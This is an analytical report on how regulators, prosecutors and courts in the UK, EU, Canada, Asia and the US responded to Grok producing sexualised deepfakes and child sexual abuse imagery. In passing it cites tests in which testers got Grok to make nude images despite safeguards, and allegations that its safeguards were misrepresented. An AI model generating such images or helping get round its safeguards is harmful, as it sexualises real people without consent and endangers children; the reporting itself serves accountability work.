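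Musk's charge is a weak objection to the investigation, because the case concerns illegal content, Ofcom does not choose which posts come down, and the Act does not require X to hide anything from people in other countries. It is a much stronger objection to a block, which would cut people in the UK off from all the lawful speech on X to stop a small part of its content. Concern about the Act goes well beyond Musk. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, notes that some critics see it as a threat to free expression and privacy, while others want it strengthened to deal with AI.

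Ofcom was wary of a block. In January it called business disruption measures "a significant regulatory intervention", and in February it added that the law sets a high bar and that it was unlikely to seek blocks routinely because they could affect freedom of expression. Its handling of a suicide forum indicates that it would issue a provisional decision before going to court. It warned the forum's provider that, if the breaches continued, it was prepared to go to court soon after the provider had had time to respond to such a decision. Ofcom has not issued a provisional decision in X's case. X's restrictions of 14 January also made a block harder to justify, because Ofcom would have to persuade a court that serious non-compliance was continuing.

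A block on X would probably have done little about the forum images. Standalone Grok would have remained available, and people who use software to reach a dark-web forum can use similar tools to get around a national block. A block would have been more effective against the publicly posted images on X that undressed women, at least for viewers in the UK, but that was the problem X could fix most quickly by changing Grok.

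### The Information Commissioner

Data protection law offers a way around the gap in chatbot regulation. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, opened formal investigations into X and xAI. The ICO (2026) is examining how the companies processed personal data in connection with Grok, including whether they did so lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful altered images. According to Ofcom, the investigations cover Grok's development and deployment.

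Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* called data protection law arguably the more straightforward route. A photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data whether Grok alters it on X or in a private session, so the ICO does not need to show that anyone shared the result. Its reach over the forum images depends on whether the users altered photographs of real girls, which the IWF did not disclose. If the girls do not exist, the images may contain nobody's personal data, although the ICO could still ask what photographs xAI had trained Grok on. The ICO does not appear to have announced an outcome.

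### New offences, and powers not yet used

The quickest change in the law concerned users. In summer 2025, Parliament passed an offence of creating, or asking someone to create, an intimate image of an adult without consent, but ministers had not brought it into force. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, which the government made on 15 January, did so on 6 February. The law firm Wiggin, in *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, says the Grok controversy prompted ministers to act. Until then, it was a crime to share such an image but not to make one. The change did not affect the forum images, since making CSAM was already illegal.

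The government also wants platforms to treat this as a priority offence, meaning one they must take active steps to prevent. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) confirmed the plan to peers in February.

Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it has been an offence since 29 June to make or supply something for use as a generator of fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that was its intended use. The offence clearly covers an app advertised as a way to undress people. Grok is a harder case because it is a general image generator that people can also use this way. A prosecutor could point to its "spicy mode" and the warnings xAI had received, while xAI could argue that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent non-consensual images, which is a defence.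 Mindgard's July test, in which Grok produced nude images of women, came after the offence took effect, but a skilled tester can get past reasonable precautions. The offence covers conduct abroad by British nationals and UK bodies, but xAI is American, so a prosecutor would probably have to argue that offering Grok to people in England amounts to supplying it there.

A separate offence covers tools made or adapted to create CSAM, and carries up to five years in prison. It had not come into force by late July, and is unlikely to apply to xAI when it does. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and that it targets offenders who optimise models for abuse imagery. The offence might cover the second tool that a forum user used for the Category A video, but only if someone had made or adapted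 that tool to create CSAM.

The government has made less progress on the testing defence it proposed in November 2025 than the announcements suggest. Hanson, in *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower*, widened the plan to cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate imagery. But the Act only gives ministers the power to create a defence through regulations. Until they do, the IWF and developers face much the same legal risk as in January when they test models for CSAM.

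Ministers have taken a similar approach to chatbots. The Act lets them amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content, and they could use it to give services like standalone Grok duties similar to those X already has. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) concluded in June that this "only lays the groundwork". While the bill was still before Parliament, Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* noted that it would allow ministers to change any provision of the Online Safety Act for this purpose. That would let them close the gap quickly, but with less parliamentary scrutiny than a new act would receive.

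They do not seem to have used it yet. Woodhouse's October briefing still describes the Act as applying to user-to-user and search services, with separate rules for pornography. In September, Lisa Nandy, who now leads on online safety, promised MPs new legislation (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). Its main aim is to make phones and tablets stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images, which would not prevent an adult from altering a child's school photograph.

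Victims on X stand to benefit more from another part of the Crime and Policing Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report. Had this rule applied in January, the student who reported altered pictures of herself and heard nothing could have held X to that deadline. However, only some of the Act's provisions took effect in June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

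On 16 November, Ofcom set out tougher measures for sites and apps in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) and submitted them to the Secretary of State as draft changes to its codes of practice. The codes apply to services already under the Online Safety Act, so they alone cannot give Ofcom authority over an image that someone makes privately with standalone Grok.

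## What other authorities and courts did

Canada's privacy regulator opened its case three days after Ofcom did and, unlike Ofcom, has reached a conclusion. On 11 June 2026 it found that xAI and X Corp., which runs X, had both broken PIPEDA, Canada's privacy law for businesses. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) said that Grok's image tool had launched "without proper safeguards or sufficient consideration of potential privacy harms".

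### Canada's finding

In *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reasoned that a fake picture of a recognisable person is still that person's information, even though it shows something that never happened. Sexual images are sensitive, and someone who posts a holiday photo does not expect a stranger to sexualise it, so the companies needed the express consent of the person depicted. They acknowledged that they had no process for obtaining it.

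The companies argued that users decide what Grok makes. xAI said that the person who types the request collects and uses the information. Both companies also said that PIPEDA did not require them to get consent because people used the tools for "personal" and "artistic" purposes. The Commissioner disagreed because the companies built and host the tool, take in the photos and requests, and do all this as a business.

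PIPEDA also limits companies to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The Commissioner accepted that offering an image editor is a legitimate business, but not if the editor sexualises people without their consent. The Commissioner also found that the companies could have added strong safeguards before launch at comparable cost. X Corp. did not extend its privacy assessment to Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after xAI introduced the model. xAI never assessed the public Grok account separately because it regarded the account as another way to reach existing features. It rated the periodic generation of sexual deepfakes as a "low" risk.

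The investigation also obtained information that outside researchers could not have collected. The companies said they had learned of the problem and started a crisis protocol on 28 December, three days before Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. They said that on 8 January they had blocked the Grok account from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. If so, that explains why AI Forensics saw such images decline before X announced its ban on the 14th. The companies also said they had applied the same block to standalone Grok on 14 January, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that Reuters got sexualised pictures from it afterwards.

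By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts reported by users in Canada that it identified as CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery. The figure does not separate imagery of children from imagery of adults, and it excludes unreported material. For standalone Grok, xAI told the Commissioner that it had no reliable way to produce such a breakdown. xAI may therefore not know how much illegal imagery its app has made, although it may hold records that would allow a count. X Corp. said its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but did not give the baseline.

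The finding is much better supported on the companies' conduct than on the images. The Commissioner relied on the companies' submissions and public sources, and did not take a position on how many images there were. The conclusion that CSAM and intimate imagery had been present was based partly on the companies not denying it. As with the ICO's investigations, the reasoning would apply to the forum images only if they showed real girls.

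The Commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could show its safeguards worked. They refused, saying their newer protections made a suspension unwarranted, but agreed to an annual independent audit, proactive monitoring for sexual deepfakes, and quarterly reports with statistics. The Commissioner imposed no fine and classed the complaint as well-founded but not resolved. The audit would cover standalone Grok, so it could provide the independent measurement that has been missing, but the companies promised the audit to the regulator, not to the public.

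### Investigations still open

The European Commission opened its case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risk that their services will spread illegal content or cause other widespread harm. They must also assess a new feature before launch if it would critically change those risks. ICTbusiness' *EC Launches Probe Into X Over Grok Issues* reports that the Commission is checking whether X submitted such an assessment for Grok.

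Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and that one classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images, which misreads CCDH's estimate but does not affect what X's reports contain. If the Commission agrees that X should have assessed Grok, it can establish that failure from documents, without counting or grading images.

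Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, although X could answer that it is a separate service. The Canadian investigation supports Vergnolle's argument. The "Edit image" button that appeared on X in late December sent users to the standalone Grok website, and they could then post the result back on X. Someone who started on X could therefore have made the image in standalone Grok, which also makes it harder to guess which version the forum users had.

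On 3 December Vergnolle still treated the Commission's case as undecided. The next formal step would be preliminary findings, to which X could reply before any decision. The Commission took more than two and a half years to reach that step in a case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, issuing its preliminary findings only this month, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). A final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

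X would probably challenge a fine over Grok. The Commission fined it €120 million in late 2025, after a two-year investigation into its blue checkmarks and other matters, and X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the penalty. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X, and that a senior official accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach". That case does not concern Grok, but the objection that Brussels is regulating American companies would apply equally to a Grok fine.

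Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in February. It is examining whether X had a lawful basis for processing people's data through Grok, built in data protection from the start, and assessed the impact beforehand. It does not appear to have announced a result. Canada has already found the companies' assessments inadequate, though under a different law.

Irish police said on 14 January that they were investigating 200 reports of Grok-generated images. By 3 March the number had reached 244, about half of them involving suspected CSAM. The reports are not confirmed crimes, and some may concern images that are lawful or that came from another tool. Police can seize devices and demand account records, which is the kind of evidence the IWF's public finding lacks. They do not appear to have published how many cases have led to charges.

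The French inquiry is also criminal, but it targets X and its leadership. Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over alleged abuse of its algorithms and fraudulent extraction of data when ministers reported Grok's output to them on 2 January. The prosecutors widened the case to cover sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial, and on 3 February they searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. Vergnolle cites a March report in Le Monde that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfakes controversy to inflate X's value.

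The prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not attend. The prosecutors' office told the BBC that absences were "not an obstacle to continuing the investigation", and there has been no sign since then that it has dropped the case or brought it to trial. Any material that investigators took from the Paris offices might be evidence of what Grok made, but they have not made it public.

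### The temporary blocks

Three Asian governments blocked Grok, though not the whole of X, while British ministers only threatened a block. Indonesia announced its block on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day. The Philippines blocked the chatbot on 16 January, citing its laws on child pornography and cybercrime.

The Philippines lifted its five-day block on 21 January after xAI committed to removing specific tools to address officials' concerns about child safety. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X said it had added safety measures, and Indonesia did so on 1 February.

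Japan took a softer approach. Officials summoned X's Japanese subsidiary on 9 January and gave it written questions, but a week later the minister responsible said X had still not answered. Japan's AI law carries no penalties. Blocking a service may be more likely to make a company respond, but X announced worldwide restrictions on 14 January, before the Philippine block began, so it is hard to say how much the blocks added. The three governments that imposed blocks restored access based on what the companies said they had done or would do. None of them seems to have published a test showing that Grok had stopped making the images.

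### Civil claims

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January. She had said that users made sexualised images from her photos, including one taken when she was a child. On 16 March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in California. They allege that a Grok user altered pictures of them without their knowledge to create CSAM. They are seeking damages and an immediate order to stop Grok from producing such images.

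The Tennessee case is closer to the IWF's concerns than any other lawsuit. It may also be easier to prove than anything about the forum, because the victims can identify themselves and the original pictures, and they accuse a particular user of using a particular tool. If they show that Grok made the images, that would be direct evidence of the capability that Musk's "literally zero" statement appeared to deny.

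In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato sued xAI on 3 June for misuse of private information, alleging that people had used Grok to create fake sexualised images of her. Her claim concerns her privacy, not xAI's duties under the Online Safety Act, so it does not depend on Ofcom's limited powers over chatbots.

State and local authorities in the US have mostly used consumer protection law. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. On 23 January, 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop Grok from generating sexual deepfakes, and Baltimore sued in March. Virginia and Oregon filed separate but similar lawsuits on 23 November against several Musk companies, including xAI, X and SpaceX.

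The states allege that Grok's weak safeguards were a business decision. Virginia alleges that xAI removed industry-standard protections to win users for a "lagging product", and that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". It cites the "spicy mode" and xAI's published instructions for Grok, in which it says xAI told the model to "assume good intent" and put few limits on sexual content. It also says that most major developers designed their products to refuse such requests.

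Rankin reports that Virginia also accuses the companies of misrepresenting their safeguards, and says X's January announcement about edits to pictures of real people was misleading because users could still make such edits in standalone Grok. Misrepresentation may be easier to prove than a deliberate decision to do without safeguards, since the court can compare what X said with what Grok did. X can reply that its announcement concerned X and made no promise about the standalone app. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, an order against further breaches, and the return of any profits from them.

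The company blames "bad actors", a defence that Canada rejected. It says it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics", and it has brought at least three federal lawsuits against users, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). But a user can commit a crime with a product that its maker sold without reasonable protections, and suing the user does not show that the protections were reasonable. The Canadian finding does not bind an American court, which will apply a different law.

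The company has a better argument against the claim that it removed safeguards. It told the Canadian regulator that before the surge it already screened requests and outputs, and checked images against lists of known CSAM. Such lists are good at catching copies of old images but generally cannot recognise a new one that Grok has just made, so the main dispute will be over how strict the other filters were and who chose their settings.

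Disclosure, the process in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, could answer that. A court could order xAI to produce records that outsiders cannot sample, including private requests and outputs in standalone Grok, the results of its own safety tests, and internal messages about loosening or tightening the filters. Lawyers could then have experts draw a proper sample, even if xAI has never counted the images itself. They could also check the claim, which Vergnolle attributes to internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. This evidence may not become public, because the parties may settle or the court may seal the records. The states' complaints draw heavily on news reports, so for now they mostly add allegations rather than new evidence.

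### The EU's ban on nudification tools

On 2 December the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that make CSAM or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban is part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, and it prohibits companies from offering such systems in the EU. It covers standalone chatbots as well as social networks, so it does not have the same gap as the UK's Online Safety Act.

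The regulation bans outright any app that exists to undress people. It bans a general image generator such as Grok only if the prohibited images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse. After January, xAI could hardly call the outcome unforeseeable, so a case against it would depend on its safeguards. The regulation measures these partly against the state of the art, so the refusals that Reuters got from rival chatbots would have counted against xAI in January. Mindgard's test in July is weaker evidence because ChatGPT failed it too.

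The ban also applies to "deployers" who use a system to make the prohibited material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so most individual offenders are dealt with under criminal law instead. Authorised testing for CSAM is allowed where national law provides a defence. The UK has not yet put such a defence in place.

For images of adults, the EU ban covers only realistic ones that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It expressly excludes partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, and most of the pictures that flooded X in January showed people in bikinis or underwear. Canadian MPs went further this spring when they amended a criminal justice bill to cover "nearly nude" AI images. The EU's rule on children does not require an identifiable victim, so it can cover images of children who do not exist. But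 its definition comes from a 2011 directive that is narrower than the UK's test of indecency, so some Category C images may fall outside it.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the ban's first day, the Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. Its guidelines on how the ban works are still in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027.

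*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most visited nudification websites were still available in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. When ten sites were given a realistic picture of a woman or man who did not exist, none refused it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free.

The sites ask users to tick a box confirming consent. The test picture did not show a real person, so the test could not establish whether the sites would stop someone who had no consent.

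Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new law and asks whether it should instead vigorously enforce the rules it already has. This argument is persuasive for the images on X, because the DSA already required X to assess the risks of its service, X's reports left Grok out, and a ban that began in December does nothing about what happened in January. It is less persuasive for standalone Grok and small nudification sites, because the DSA duties at issue in the Commission's case apply to very large platforms. The Commission had identified a potential gap for systems that generate this material when it reviewed the AI Act, and the new ban lets regulators act against the maker of a tool even when nobody posts the images on a social network.
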